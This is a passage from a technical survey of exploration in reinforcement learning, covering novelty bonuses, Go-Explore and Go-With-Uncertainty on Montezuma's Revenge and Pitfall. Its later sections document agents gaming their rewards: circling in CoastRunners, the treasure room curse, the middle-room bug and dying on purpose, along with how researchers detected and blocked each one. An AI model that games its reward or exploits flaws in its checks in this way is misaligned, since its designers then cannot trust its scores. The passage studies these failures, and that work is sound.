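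The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the next screen has features A with probability p and features B otherwise. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is pA + (1 − p)B, and the error that remains is

$$p\,(1-p)\,\lVert A - B \rVert^2$$

This is zero only if the outcome is certain or A and B are identical. With p = 0.25, it stays at about 19 percent of the squared distance between A and B, however long the agent practises.

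Sticky actions create this situation in Montezuma's Revenge. When Joe stands at the edge of a room, one more step either takes him into the next room or leaves him where he is, depending on whether the game repeats his previous action. The two screens look very different, so the prediction error is large. Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for errors in predicting the next screen, and it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, averaging 400 points. They saw similar behaviour in Private Eye and Pitfall.

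RND avoids this trap because its predictor doesn't have to guess the next screen. It only has to reproduce the target network's fixed response to the screen that appeared, which involves no chance. Random changes can still mislead RND by making screens look new, although OpenAI concluded that it is immune to the noisy-television problem. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested RND in mazes where every piece of wall changed colour at random at every step, so the agent almost never saw the same screen twice. The RND agent learned to avoid the walls, because hitting one ended the episode, but it didn't learn to explore, because moving between two squares already produced a stream of new screens. Never Give Up's exploring policy ignored the colours and searched each branch of the maze before turning back. Pitfall has a milder version of the problem, because the clock on the screen makes familiar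 places look new.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead of error. The idea is decades old, but measuring improvement was expensive. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, trains one network to predict the next screen and a second one to predict how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The bonus is

$$i = g(x, a) - \log(\text{current error})$$

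where g(x, a) is the second network's estimate of the logarithm of the earlier error. If practice reduces the error on a door from 5 to 2, the bonus is log 5 − log 2, or about 0.92. Static on a television has the same error before and after the update, so it earns nothing on average.

Hou and colleagues tested their agent's resistance to noise in a simulated maze with 2,176 positions. It visited 1,434 positions on average when one wall displayed random pixels, and 1,340 when an idle action replaced the view with a random photograph. Both were the best results in their condition, but without noise another method was slightly ahead with 1,276. In a version of the task in which a car has to get out of a valley, an action that produced random observations reduced their agent's coverage from 76.5 to 67.0 percent of the possible states. RND's coverage fell from 45.5 to 28.0 percent, and that of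 a method that rewards disagreement between several predictors fell from 91.2 to 61.0 percent. Their agent lost less coverage than either of these methods, but four of the six competing methods covered more states than it did when there was no noise.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on three Atari games, each with and without added noise, and it had the best score in four of the six comparisons. Noise reduced its score by less than 5 percent, while the strongest competitor on noise-free Space Invaders fell to zero when noise was added. On Montezuma's Revenge, the method began to score after about 20 million steps, while RND took 50 million. Their own version of Never Give Up scored nothing in 50 million steps, but the original had trained for 35 billion frames, so this is not a fair test of Never Give Up.

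### What agents did to collect the bonus

Danger, like noise, can keep agents from exploring further. Burda and colleagues noticed that once an RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often stayed near danger. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that such moments stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to reach and survive, so the agent keeps receiving a bonus for them.

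Some agents avoided finishing a task because finishing would have ended the novelty. OpenAI describes an agent that played Pong for the novelty bonus alone and tried to prolong the game instead of winning it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a small room for Agent57's tests in which touching a coin earned a point but ended the episode. A policy that gives enough weight to novelty does best in this room by visiting every square except the one with the coin. They see the same conflict in Surround, where trapping the opponent earns a point but sends the player back to the start.

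The side effects of a bonus can also help. In Bowling, OpenAI's agent did better than agents trained on the score, apparently because the scoreboard's flashing after a strike was hard to predict.

All of these agents earned high rewards in training, where the reward was either the bonus alone or the bonus combined with the score. An agent that repeatedly jumps over the skull in Montezuma's Revenge is exploiting a flaw in the bonus, which the researchers intended as a measure of useful exploration but which also rewards pointless risks. The jumps add nothing to the game's score, whereas exploiting a flaw in the game's own scoring would still earn reward if the bonus were zero.

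Never Give Up trains policies that share a network but give different weights (β) to the novelty bonus. With β = 0, the agent averaged 19.6 in Pong and 99.7 in Boxing. With β = 0.3, it averaged −9.7 and 3.8. The second policy also discounts future rewards more heavily, but many agents that play Pong well discount them at the same rate, so the bonus probably explains the difference in Pong.

Agents can find these exploits through undirected variation in their actions, even in a game where such variation would almost never lead them to the next key. Jumping back over a skull or returning to the previous room is only a few steps from what the agent was already doing, and it receives the bonus almost immediately.

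## Saving states and exploring onward from them

An agent with a novelty bonus still starts every episode at the beginning of the game, so it has to return to the edge of what it has explored before it can find anything new. Ecoffet and colleagues describe two ways this can fail, detachment and derailment, and designed Go-Explore to avoid both.

### Detachment and derailment

Detachment happens when an agent loses track of a promising area before it has finished exploring it. For example, an agent that starts between two mazes might explore half of the west maze, using up the bonus along the way, and then wander into the east maze, where the bonus is still intact. By the time it finishes there, training on the new experience may have overwritten what its network learned about the route through the west maze. The bonus along that route is gone too, so nothing leads the agent back to where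 it stopped. Letting the bonus recover over time doesn't help much, because the agent can become detached again in the same way.

Derailment happens when an agent's own exploration stops it from getting back to a place it has already found. An agent that explores by varying its actions does so along the whole route back. Suppose a promising place is 600 decisions away and any random action on the way ruins the attempt. An agent that acts at random 1 percent of the time will arrive in about 0.24 percent of its episodes, and will then take only about one random action in its next 100 steps. At 10 percent, it would arrive in fewer than one in 10²⁷ episodes, though it would then take about ten random actions in its next 100 steps.

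Lowering the exploration rate during training has a similar drawback, because the agent can reach the place reliably only once it has almost stopped exploring. An entropy bonus creates the same conflict because it applies equally in familiar and unfamiliar places.

Ecoffet and colleagues found signs of derailment in the robot arm task described earlier. They gave PPO a bonus for reaching rarely visited configurations of the arm and the object. In all 20 training runs they analysed, the gripper closed around the object at least once. But in 18 of them, the agent grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it merely touched it, although grasping often earned some of the highest bonuses available. No agent trained this way received the task's reward, even after two billion frames. The agents had discovered the grasp and had an incentive to repeat it, so the problem was getting back to it.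 Random variation in their actions is a plausible cause, though PPO may also have learned too little from each rare grasp.

### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore stores the situations it has visited in an archive and resumes exploration from them. The 2019 version begins with only the starting state in its archive and repeats these steps:

1. It chooses a stored situation, with a preference for those it has rarely seen or chosen before.
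2. It restores the emulator to exactly that state.
3. It takes 100 random steps, repeating the previous action with a probability of 95 percent at each step. It stops early if the episode ends.
4. It shrinks each screen it sees to a greyscale image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. Screens that produce the same small image belong to the same cell.
5. It adds every new cell to the archive, along with the emulator state, the score and the actions that led there. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new record replaces the old one.

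On Montezuma's Revenge, the weight that determines how likely a cell is to be chosen is, apart from a negligible constant,

$$W = 1 + \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{\text{times chosen} + 0.001}} + \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{\text{times seen} + 0.001}}$$

A cell that the algorithm has seen once and never chosen has a weight of about 4.5. A cell that it has seen 10,000 times and chosen 100 times has a weight of about 1.01, so the algorithm is less likely to choose it but still can. The 2021 version instead sets the weight to 1/√(times seen + 1), which makes a cell seen once about 70 times as likely to be chosen as one seen 10,000 times.

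The algorithm usually repeats its last action, holding each one for about 20 steps on average. Joe covers more ground as a result, because 100 steps contain only about five separate choices.

The exploration phase uses no neural network and never learns which actions work. Its actions are as undirected as a random player's, but it directs the search by choosing which saved state to explore from.

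In the earlier example, Joe must get through five equally hard stages to reach the first key. If he gets through each stage with a probability of 18 percent, a random player who always begins at the start needs about 5,300 lives to get through all five. If the algorithm saves the game after each stage, it needs about 5.6 attempts per stage, or 28 in total, because the expected attempts for each stage are added instead of multiplied. In practice it also spends attempts on other cells, but even if it picked the right one only a tenth of the time, it would need only about 280 attempts. With ten stages, the random player needs about 28 million lives, while the algorithm, still picking the right cell a tenth of the time, needs about 560 attempts.

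Each new stretch of the route is close to some state in the archive, however distant it is from the start of the game.

This phase produces a sequence of button presses, which would fail under sticky actions. A second phase therefore trains a neural network with the backward algorithm, using the discovered sequences as demonstrations. Sticky actions apply during this training and in the final test.

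### Scores with and without knowledge of the game

In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues first tested Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge with cells based only on a shrunken image of the screen. The exploration phase finished the first level in 57 of 100 runs within 1.2 billion frames and reached 35 rooms on average. The policies trained in the second phase averaged 43,763 points with sticky actions, nearly four times the best earlier result without demonstrations. They finished the first level in 99.8 percent of test games.

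On Pitfall, the same settings failed. The exploration phase reached about 22 of the 255 screens and found no reward, so there was nothing to train a policy on. It found most of its cells within the first 500 million frames and very few afterwards, probably because the small images lumped too many different situations together and the algorithm treated new places as ones already in its archive. With 16 levels of brightness instead of eight, it reached up to 30 screens but still found no treasure before it ran out of memory.

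Ecoffet and colleagues then defined the cells using knowledge of the game. For Pitfall, a cell was the player's approximate position and the screen number. For Montezuma's Revenge, it also included the level and the rooms where the player had found the keys he was holding. Simple hand-written rules extracted this information from the screen. The trained policy still received only the screen as input.

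Recording the keys helps the search save them for the end of the level, which RND agents rarely did. A state in which Joe holds two unused keys has its own cell, so it stays in the archive even if opening a door would have earned points sooner. The selection rule also favoured a cell when no other cell at the same position had more keys.

With this knowledge, the exploration phase finished an average of nine levels of Montezuma's Revenge and visited every screen of Pitfall. The table shows the average scores of the trained policies, all with sticky actions.

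| Version | Cells | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Shrunken screen | 43,763 | No reward found |
| 2019 | Knowledge of the game | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2021 | Shrunken screen, adjusted automatically | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2021 | Knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Human reference | – | 4,753 | 6,464 |

In the 2019 work on Montezuma's Revenge with game knowledge, the demonstrations ended after the third level, but the trained policies finished about 50 levels on average. Later levels are almost identical to the third, so a policy that plays the third level reliably can keep going. One run with no time limit finished 1,441 levels and scored 18 million points, compared with a human record of 1.2 million.

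The 2021 version found treasure in Pitfall without game-specific cells. Its main change was to adjust the size and brightness levels of the shrunken screen during exploration. It tries different settings on a sample of recent screens and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{H}{\sqrt{\left|\,n/T - 1\,\right| + 1}}$$

where n is the number of cells the setting produces, T is a target number, and H measures how evenly the screens are spread across the cells, with 1 meaning perfectly evenly. A setting that produces four times the target number of cells has its value halved. This discourages both lumping everything together and giving almost every screen its own cell. The selection rule changed as well, so the improvement on Pitfall can't be credited to the cells alone, but it fits the explanation for the earlier failure.

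Ecoffet and colleagues trained policies on 11 games without game-specific cells, and the policies beat the human reference in all 11. They scored 95,756 points in Private Eye, 19,671 in Solaris and 2,281 in Venture. The exploration phase alone, run without sticky actions, found action sequences that beat the human reference in all 55 games tested.

Game knowledge can also improve the choice of where to resume. Favouring cells with unvisited neighbours greatly improved exploration in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in Pitfall. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) extends this idea by adding a term to Go-Explore's selection rule that favours cells bordering an unvisited region completely surrounded by the archive. The new rule found the goal in 167 of 189 small test worlds, compared with 152 for ordinary Go-Explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, it led the search into a surrounded room sooner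 in five of six paired comparisons, but such rooms are rare in that game and the score did not change. Choosing starting points more carefully therefore adds little in that game once a good archive exists.

### The dispute over restored states

Uber, where the researchers worked, announced Go-Explore in November 2018, before the paper was ready, and said the algorithm had solved Montezuma's Revenge. In *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, a blog post from the same day, Irpan praised the idea but disputed the claim.

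Some objections were easy to address. The headline score of two million points depended on game-specific cells; without them, it was about 35,000. Irpan considered this a matter of presentation. The announced scores also came from tests without sticky actions, whereas the best earlier method had been tested with them. Irpan suggested repeating the second phase with sticky actions, and the 2019 paper reports results from doing so.

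The more serious objection was that both phases of Go-Explore's training relied on restoring the emulator to any state it had saved, while competing methods had to play from the start every time. Irpan cited research on simulated robots in which widening the range of starting states improved results more than almost any change of algorithm. Irpan also argued that researchers deliberately hide some features of a test environment from their agents so that their methods will work elsewhere, and that a method that needs restored states or a predictable world can't be used in several of the settings they care about.

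Irpan also doubted that a solution found in a predictable world could always be made reliable afterwards. Suppose an archer can aim at a tiny target worth 100 points or a large one worth 50. Without wind, the tiny target is the better choice. If wind cuts the chance of hitting it to 10 percent but leaves a 90 percent chance of hitting the large one, aiming at the tiny target earns 10 points on average and aiming at the large one earns 45. A search without wind would therefore produce a demonstration of the wrong shot, and no amount of later training would make that shot reliable in wind.

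Ecoffet and colleagues replied that in some problems, such as learning directly in the real world, the agent has to cope with chance during training as well as afterwards, while in others only the finished policy has to. Most robot learning starts in a simulator, and they saw no reason in principle to give up a simulator's ability to save and repeat situations. They proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases and limited their claims to the second.

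They accepted that a predictable simulator can mislead the search, and gave the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, either directly or by a bridge some distance away. With saved states, random actions will eventually get it across the road by luck, one gap in the traffic at a time. Because the direct route is shorter, it replaces the bridge route in the archive, although no policy could follow it safely. They suggested giving the second phase a wider range of demonstrations, including some that use the bridge. The problem was not a major obstacle in their experiments.

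Go-Explore's advantage came from combining restored states with a permanent archive, not from restoring states alone. UCT, a standard planning algorithm, also restores emulator states to try out moves, yet it scored zero on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. It starts a new search after every move and keeps no lasting record of the states it has visited. Another planner, which favours unfamiliar states within each search but also keeps no record of them afterwards, reached 5,600 points on Montezuma's Revenge.

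Irpan's objection still matters for the question of what training by trial and error misses. Go-Explore's exploration phase shows that random actions can find a distant reward if the search can resume from anywhere it has been, but not that an agent would find the same reward if it always had to start from the beginning of the game.

### Returning by a learned policy

Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that never restores a saved state. It uses PPO to train a policy to travel to the cell the algorithm chooses. Distant cells are too hard to aim for directly, so the policy is given the cells along the best known route as intermediate goals. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching each intermediate goal and 3 for reaching the chosen cell. The method also replays successful journeys, as in Oh and colleagues' self-imitation, because the policy rarely gets past a difficult obstacle at first.

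To limit derailment, the policy's actions become more random only when it is taking too long to reach its next goal. Once it arrives, it is equally likely to explore by acting at random or by pursuing further goals, some of which are neighbouring cells that the archive doesn't yet contain.

This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion. It trained with sticky actions throughout and had no control over the starting state, so it meets the two conditions Irpan had set for a more interesting solution. But it still used the game-specific cells, so it doesn't show what an agent that learns to return to earlier states can achieve without them.

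It also shows that, after returning, a policy that pursues further goals can explore better than purely random actions. At first, the policy found new cells no faster. As it learned general skills, such as getting past a type of obstacle, its advantage grew, and by the end it had discovered about four times as many cells.

### Go-With-Uncertainty

A more recent method does without cells. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, introduced Go-With-Uncertainty, which searches with 128 copies of the game, called particles, in four groups of 32. In Montezuma's Revenge, each round works as follows:

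1. Each particle picks a random action and plays for 5 to 15 steps. It holds that action most of the time, but at each step there is a 20 percent chance that it takes a freshly drawn random action instead. If it gains points, it stops at once, so that the gain is safe.
2. The algorithm saves the state of every particle that survived.
3. It picks a winner in each group, which is the surviving particle with the highest score. If several are tied, the one in the least familiar state wins.
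4. It prunes the particles that lost a life and replaces them with clones of the winner. The other survivors carry on from where they are.

If all the particles in a group die in the same round, each goes back one to three saved states. After 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to the winner's state. A group whose best score is below the best found so far moves to the state with that best score.

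The algorithm measures unfamiliarity by the prediction error from Random Network Distillation. Rewards are rare in these games, so most particles are tied on score and the algorithm usually chooses between them by unfamiliarity. It continues directly from the least familiar state, so no policy has to learn to collect a bonus, and it doesn't matter if the bonus changes faster than an agent can learn.

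### Why cloning helps

Mhammedi and Cohan illustrate the value of cloning with a search through a tree. Only one path leads to the deepest point, more than D levels down. At each of the first D levels, one branch continues along this path and the other leads into a trap. A trap has many branches, and at every level inside it, four out of six choices are immediate dead ends.

A single random walker has to pick the right branch D times in a row, which happens with a probability of

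$$2^{-D}$$

For D = 30, it needs about a billion attempts on average. Searching the tree systematically doesn't reduce the order of magnitude, because the traps contain about 2ᴰ points in total.

Now send B particles down the tree together. Let x be the share of them on the right path. At the next level, half of these stay on the path and half enter a trap, but all of them survive. Of the particles that were already in traps, only a third survive. The surviving share is therefore

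$$x + \frac{1-x}{3} = \frac{1+2x}{3}$$

Clones of random survivors then bring the number of particles back to B, and the new share on the right path is

$$x' = \frac{x/2}{(1+2x)/3} = \frac{3x}{2(1+2x)}$$

The share of particles on the right path starts at x = 1, falls to 1/2, then 3/8, then 9/28, and settles at 1/4. With 128 particles, about 32 are on the right path at any time, and they are very unlikely to all take the wrong branch at once. For D = 30, the particles take about 4,000 moves in total to reach the bottom, while a single walker needs a billion attempts. For a fixed number of particles, the number of moves grows linearly with D. If the chance of losing the path must stay below δ, the number of particles has to grow slightly with depth, and the total number of moves is proportional to D log(D/δ).

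The example depends on the traps being deadly. If a share s of the trapped particles survived each level, the share on the right path would settle at

$$x^* = \frac{1/2 - s}{1 - s}$$

which is 1/4 for s = 1/3 but reaches zero at s = 1/2. If at least half of the trapped particles survive each level, cloning random survivors no longer keeps a steady share on the right path. In Montezuma's Revenge, Joe can pace safely on a platform forever, so survival alone is a poor sign of progress, and the search needs another signal to tell it which survivors to copy.

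### Scores, and the help the method had

Mhammedi and Cohan ran the exploration phase 100 times on each of three games, with 400 million frames per run on Montezuma's Revenge and 600 million on the other two. They then trained policies with the backward algorithm. Their exploration phase ran with sticky actions, unlike Go-Explore's.

| Game | Go-Explore 2021, without game-specific cells | Go-With-Uncertainty, paths found | Go-With-Uncertainty, trained policies |
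|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 98,249 | 196,312 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 54,440 | 101,972 |
| Venture | 2,281 | 5,012 | 6,436 |

The Pitfall score is close to the game's maximum of about 112,000 and almost equal to Go-Explore's score with knowledge of the game.

The search needed the signal of unfamiliarity. When Mhammedi and Cohan chose the winner at random among the surviving particles in a test on Montezuma's Revenge, the search never finished the first level. This agrees with the tree example, in which cloning random survivors works only if the wrong branches are deadly enough. However, the test used only eight runs, and the random choice may have ignored the score as well as unfamiliarity. Leaving out the step that moves a whole group to its winner also reduced the score, but by less.

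The search used some knowledge of the games, although Mhammedi and Cohan describe their results as independent of domain-specific knowledge. It treated the loss of a single life as failure in all three games. In Pitfall, it also treated any loss of points as failure, and the game's 20-minute timer was off during exploration but on when the trained policies played. In Montezuma's Revenge, a hand-written rule prevented the search from exploiting a scoring bug.

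The rule about lost points matters most because it removes much of what makes Pitfall deceptive. The algorithm prunes any particle that loses points by running into a hazard, so the survivors are all tied at zero until one finds treasure. Standing still then has no advantage over exploring safely, and the algorithm chooses the least familiar state. The rule would hurt in a game where every route to a treasure involved losing points first.

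A second set of experiments gave the search similar help. A simulated robot hand had to open a door, hammer a nail or move a ball to a target. The search received an extra reward when the hand first touched the object, and losing contact counted as failure. On the hammer task, half of the runs found a solution within about 24,000 frames. The policies were then trained on camera images and the task's own reward, and succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of trials.

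Both Go-Explore and Go-With-Uncertainty needed fewer frames to find a high-scoring route through Montezuma's Revenge than to learn to follow it reliably. In 2019, Go-Explore explored for 1.2 billion frames without game-specific cells, then trained its policies for 4.35 billion. Go-With-Uncertainty explored for 400 million frames per run, then trained for 15 to 20 billion.

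## Unintended high-scoring behaviours and how they were found

Some exploits in Atari games are so close to ordinary play that agents find them by occasionally acting at random. Others lie behind many rooms and several keys, and were found only after a search had got that far. The distant exploits in Montezuma's Revenge are the best available test of whether agents failed to use exploits only because they couldn't reach them.

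### Exploits close to ordinary play

Bellemare and colleagues list eight games in which ε-greedy agents found score exploits: Beam Rider, Kangaroo, Krull, Kung-Fu Master, Road Runner, Seaquest, Tutankham and Up 'n Down. Their 2016 taxonomy classes all eight as easy to explore. Bellemare and colleagues don't describe the individual exploits, but the list shows that undirected exploration can find unwanted high-scoring behaviour in several games.

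Researchers looked for exploits only in the easy games. In a hard game, an ε-greedy agent doesn't find any high-scoring policy, so its play can't reveal whether the scoring has a flaw. Montezuma's Revenge was not on their list of games with exploits, but it turned out to have at least two bugs that can give points indefinitely.

An agent can miss even a nearby exploit. In Kangaroo, DQN averaged 4,170 points after 200 million frames with sticky actions, but A3C averaged 47. With a novelty bonus, A3C averaged 5,476. We can't tell from these scores which agents used the exploit, but A3C without the bonus can't have gained much from it.

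The best-known exploit comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that is not part of the Atari collection. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that drove in circles in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and lost every race.

DeepMind (2020) traces this behaviour to the reward. The goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible, but the agent was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the track. Designers add such shaping rewards to guide learning, but they can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose the whole course has 30 blocks worth one point each, and a boat can drive in a ten-second circle that hits three reappearing blocks each time. After 100 seconds, it has earned 30 points, as many as the whole course offers, and it can keep earning more.

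A shaping reward avoids this problem if it is potential-based. The designer gives each situation s a value Φ(s), such as the distance covered along the track, and rewards a move from s to s′ with

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discounting (γ = 1), a boat that circles back to its starting point earns zero in total, because it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out.

The blocks probably also made circling easy to discover because they were along the track. The agent could hit some while racing and then only had to turn back for more. Better exploration would not have prevented this, because circling was the best policy under that reward. The agent in *Q-Learning Lab* that kept falling into a rewarded pit, however, would have earned more by walking on to the goal.

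### The treasure room curse

Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room, where the player can collect gems worth 1,000 points each, ten times as much as the first key. The game normally moves the player to the next level after a while, but a specific sequence of actions prevents this, so the player can stay indefinitely while new gems keep appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues came across this bug, known as the treasure room curse, with Go-Explore, but an online list of Atari secrets already included it.

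The highest-scoring path used the curse in 51 of the 57 exploration runs that finished the first level without game-specific cells. Ecoffet and colleagues report that no agent without directed exploration had finished that level, so those agents had little chance of finding the curse.

Go-Explore is well suited to finding a bug like this. Because its archive keeps the highest-scoring path to each cell, the search can save its progress after each gem and continue from there. It also doesn't have to learn to trigger the curse reliably, because after one lucky attempt the archive contains a state in which the curse is already active.

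Ecoffet and colleagues removed the cursed paths before training any policies so that the bug would not inflate their scores. They discarded every path that ended on a lower level than the highest one in the archive. This works because a cursed path can't leave its treasure room, so it ends on a lower level than a path that did leave that room. As a result, they did not test whether a policy trained on cursed paths would have learned to trigger the bug under sticky actions.

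The curse mattered much less when Go-Explore used knowledge of the game. The search then preferred cells on the highest level it had reached. In the version published in 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues multiplied a cell's weight by

$$0.1^{\,L-l}$$

where l is the cell's level and L is the highest level in the archive. Once the search has reached level four, a cell on level one therefore has a thousandth of the weight of a similar cell on level four.

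In the 2019 experiments with game knowledge, each of the 50 runs finished at least seven levels, and none of the highest-scoring paths used the curse. The search still spent some time exploiting it, but could score more by continuing to later levels. The runs averaged 148,220 points over about nine levels, or roughly 16,000 points per level. A path that used the curse would have needed about 16 extra gems to make up for each level it missed.

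The 2021 version without game knowledge had no information about levels, so it could not favour higher ones. But it took its demonstrations only from paths that had reached the end of an episode, which may have excluded cursed paths, since a game can continue indefinitely in the treasure room. If so, that would also help explain why the exploration phase averaged only 24,758 points by this measure, compared with 57,439 in 2019, although it ran for longer. The cells and the selection rule had also changed, so this is only one possible explanation.

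An agent trained with Random Network Distillation, another directed method, finished the level before Go-Explore did, in 10 percent of its runs by Ecoffet and colleagues' count. They do not say whether that agent ever triggered the curse. The curse prevents an agent from going on to level two, so the agent can't have triggered it on level one in any game where it reached level two. It might have triggered the curse in other games, but with a best score of 17,500 points, it can't have collected many extra gems.

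### The middle-room bug

While testing Go-With-Uncertainty, Mhammedi and Cohan found a second scoring bug, which no one had documented before 2026.

The bug is in the middle room of each level, the one with a torch and a rolling skull. Joe jumps left from a rope on the right-hand side and touches the platform where the skull patrols. If he is carrying a key, the game takes it and awards points, although he would normally have to open a door to earn points for a key.

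Joe can score from the bug only once per key, but the key in the first room reappears after a while, so he can go back for it, return to the middle room and repeat the trick any number of times.

To trigger the bug, Joe must have a key when he reaches the skull's platform in the middle room. On the first level, he uses his first key to open a door out of the starting room, so he has to get another and keep it. Agents trained with novelty bonuses tended to use their keys at the first opportunity, so they may have passed through the middle room many times without being able to trigger the bug.

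The loop was a serious problem for Go-With-Uncertainty because the method ranks its copies of the game by score first. A copy that gains points from the bug can rank first and draw the other groups to its state, so the whole search can end up repeating the loop on one level.

Mhammedi and Cohan blocked the bug with a detector that runs whenever a copy gains points:

1. It cuts a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from the screen and compares it with patches recorded in the middle rooms of different levels. A close match means that Joe is in that room.
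2. It examines the area around the rope in the last four frames. A sudden large change between consecutive frames suggests that Joe has just jumped off the rope.

If both checks are positive, the search treats the copy as dead and replaces it with a clone of the current winner. The detector detects only this bug, and Mhammedi and Cohan could build it only after they knew what to look for. They do not report how often the search had used the bug before they blocked it.

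The detector was part of the exploration phase. Mhammedi and Cohan then trained policies on the game's own rewards, without the extra signals used during exploration, so the bug could still earn points. They do not report any trained policy using it. The demonstrations avoided the bug, so a policy would have had to discover it through variation in its own play. The exploit may have been too far from what the policies were doing for them to find it, but Mhammedi and Cohan do not say whether they checked.

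### The reappearing key

Salimans and Chen started their agent's training episodes from states in a human demonstration. Nearly nine minutes into the agent's game, a key reappeared, to the researchers' surprise, and the agent used it to take a different route from the demonstrator. Undirected exploration was enough to find this opportunity because the demonstration had brought the agent close to it.

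Some of Mhammedi and Cohan's highest-scoring policies used the key more systematically. They moved back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key returned, instead of travelling to distant rooms for other keys. This sometimes let them finish a level faster and contributed to the high scores of the best training runs. One of those runs averaged 263,111 points, compared with 196,312 across all ten runs.

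Mhammedi and Cohan call the reappearing key a feature of the game, not a bug, and did nothing to prevent its use. They point out that some levels require using the first room's key more than once. The designers must therefore have wanted the key to return, though they may not have expected players to move back and forth between two rooms until it did. The behaviour is better described as an unexpected strategy than a clear exploit.

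The middle-room bug depends on the same feature. Blocking the key's return would have stopped the endless scoring loop but made some levels impossible to finish, so Mhammedi and Cohan had to block the particular way of earning points.

### Losing lives on purpose

When Joe loses a life in Montezuma's Revenge, he reappears where he entered the room. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues considered this a pure waste of the player's time because it returned him to a place he had already seen. The later version of Go-Explore learns a policy for returning to saved situations. The game has no penalty for losing a life, and this policy learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster.

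An agent needs little exploration to discover that it can die, but dying saves time only if the agent already has a reason to go back, such as having fetched a key from the far side of a room. The agent may therefore benefit from dying only after it has learned to do something useful in the room.

Pitfall has a different shortcut, which Ecoffet and colleagues knew about from the start. A player who loses a life reappears on the left side of the screen, so one who enters from the right and soon dies skips any hazards in the middle. The researchers therefore did not end Pitfall episodes when the player lost a life.

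Sacrificing lives as a shortcut caused a problem in Montezuma's Revenge because of a bug in the Arcade Learning Environment. The bug, which isn't in the original game, stops a player on the last life from moving to the next level. Ecoffet and colleagues found that their policy frequently reached the treasure room on its last life and got stuck. They solved the problem by ending each episode at the first death, which also removed any advantage from sacrificing lives.

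Another fault in the same software affected only agents that scored more than a million points. When the score passed one million, the counter rolled over, and the software treated this as a loss of a million points. This would have discouraged agents from passing one million during training. No agent before Go-Explore had come near that score. Ecoffet and colleagues corrected the fault, and their best policies went on to average more than 1.7 million points.

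Searches also produced unexpected solutions in simulated robotics. Go-Explore's robot arm was rewarded for getting an object onto a shelf, and it sometimes threw the object there and sometimes put it down gently. To keep the object on the shelf, Ecoffet and colleagues penalized removing it and let episodes continue for a while after it arrived. Mhammedi and Cohan took a similar precaution with a four-legged robot in a maze, counting an attempt as a failure if the robot flipped over on the same step as it reached the goal.

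### The behaviours compared

| Behaviour | What the agent must reach first | How it was found | How often it was used | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score exploits in eight Atari games | Little beyond ordinary play | ε-greedy exploration | Not reported | Listed the games separately |
| Circling in CoastRunners | Blocks along the track | Training with a reward for hitting blocks | Repeatedly, while losing every race | Published it as an example of a faulty reward |
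| Treasure room curse | The last room of a level | Go-Explore, using saved states | In the best path of 51 of the 57 runs that finished level one; in no best path with game knowledge | Removed cursed paths before training policies |
| Middle-room bug | The middle room, with an unused key | Go-With-Uncertainty | Not reported | Built a detector and treated use of the bug as death |
| Reappearing key | The first room, after a wait | PPO started from demonstration states | By some of the highest-scoring policies in 2026 | Allowed it |
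| Losing lives on purpose | A room where dying saves time | Go-Explore, returning by a learned policy | No count, but the agent often reached the treasure room with no lives left | Ended episodes at the first death |

### Access or preference

An agent may fail to use an exploit because it can't reach it, or because it reaches it but doesn't adopt it. These possibilities can be written as a product:

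$$P(\text{use}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{trigger} \mid \text{reach}) \times P(\text{keep} \mid \text{trigger})$$

For the treasure room curse, finishing the first level is a reasonable stand-in for reaching the exploit. Go-Explore finished it in 57 of 100 runs without game knowledge, and in 51 of those 57 runs, or 89 percent, the best path used the curse. The last two probabilities therefore multiply to about 0.89, so each must be at least that high. The biggest obstacle was reaching the room. The 89 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 57 runs, but its 95 percent confidence interval is still about 79 to 95 percent.

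This is good evidence that access was the main barrier for a search that ranks paths by score. It is weaker evidence about ordinary agents. First, 89 percent is a share of runs, and each run could make a huge number of attempts in the treasure room, so the chance of triggering the curse on a single visit could be very small. Second, Go-Explore automatically keeps a lucky success, whereas a learning agent has to change its policy enough to repeat it. A2C often picked up the first key in its best episodes but still failed to learn from it, and the same could happen with an exploit.

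The runs with game knowledge show that reaching the treasure room isn't always enough for a search to exploit the bug. Each run finished at least seven levels, so they had passed through many more treasure rooms than the other runs, yet none of their best paths used the curse. The bug was still in the game, and the gems were still worth 1,000 points. Ecoffet and colleagues had changed where the search concentrated, and it then found a way to score more within the available time. With unlimited time, a cursed path could eventually have overtaken any finite score, so the result also depends on when the search stops.

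A lack of reports about an exploit is weak evidence that agents didn't use it. Researchers noticed the treasure room curse when it inflated scores, the middle-room bug when it trapped the search on one level, and the sacrificed lives when they left agents unable to continue. An exploit that added a few hundred points and then let the agent carry on as usual would be much easier to miss.

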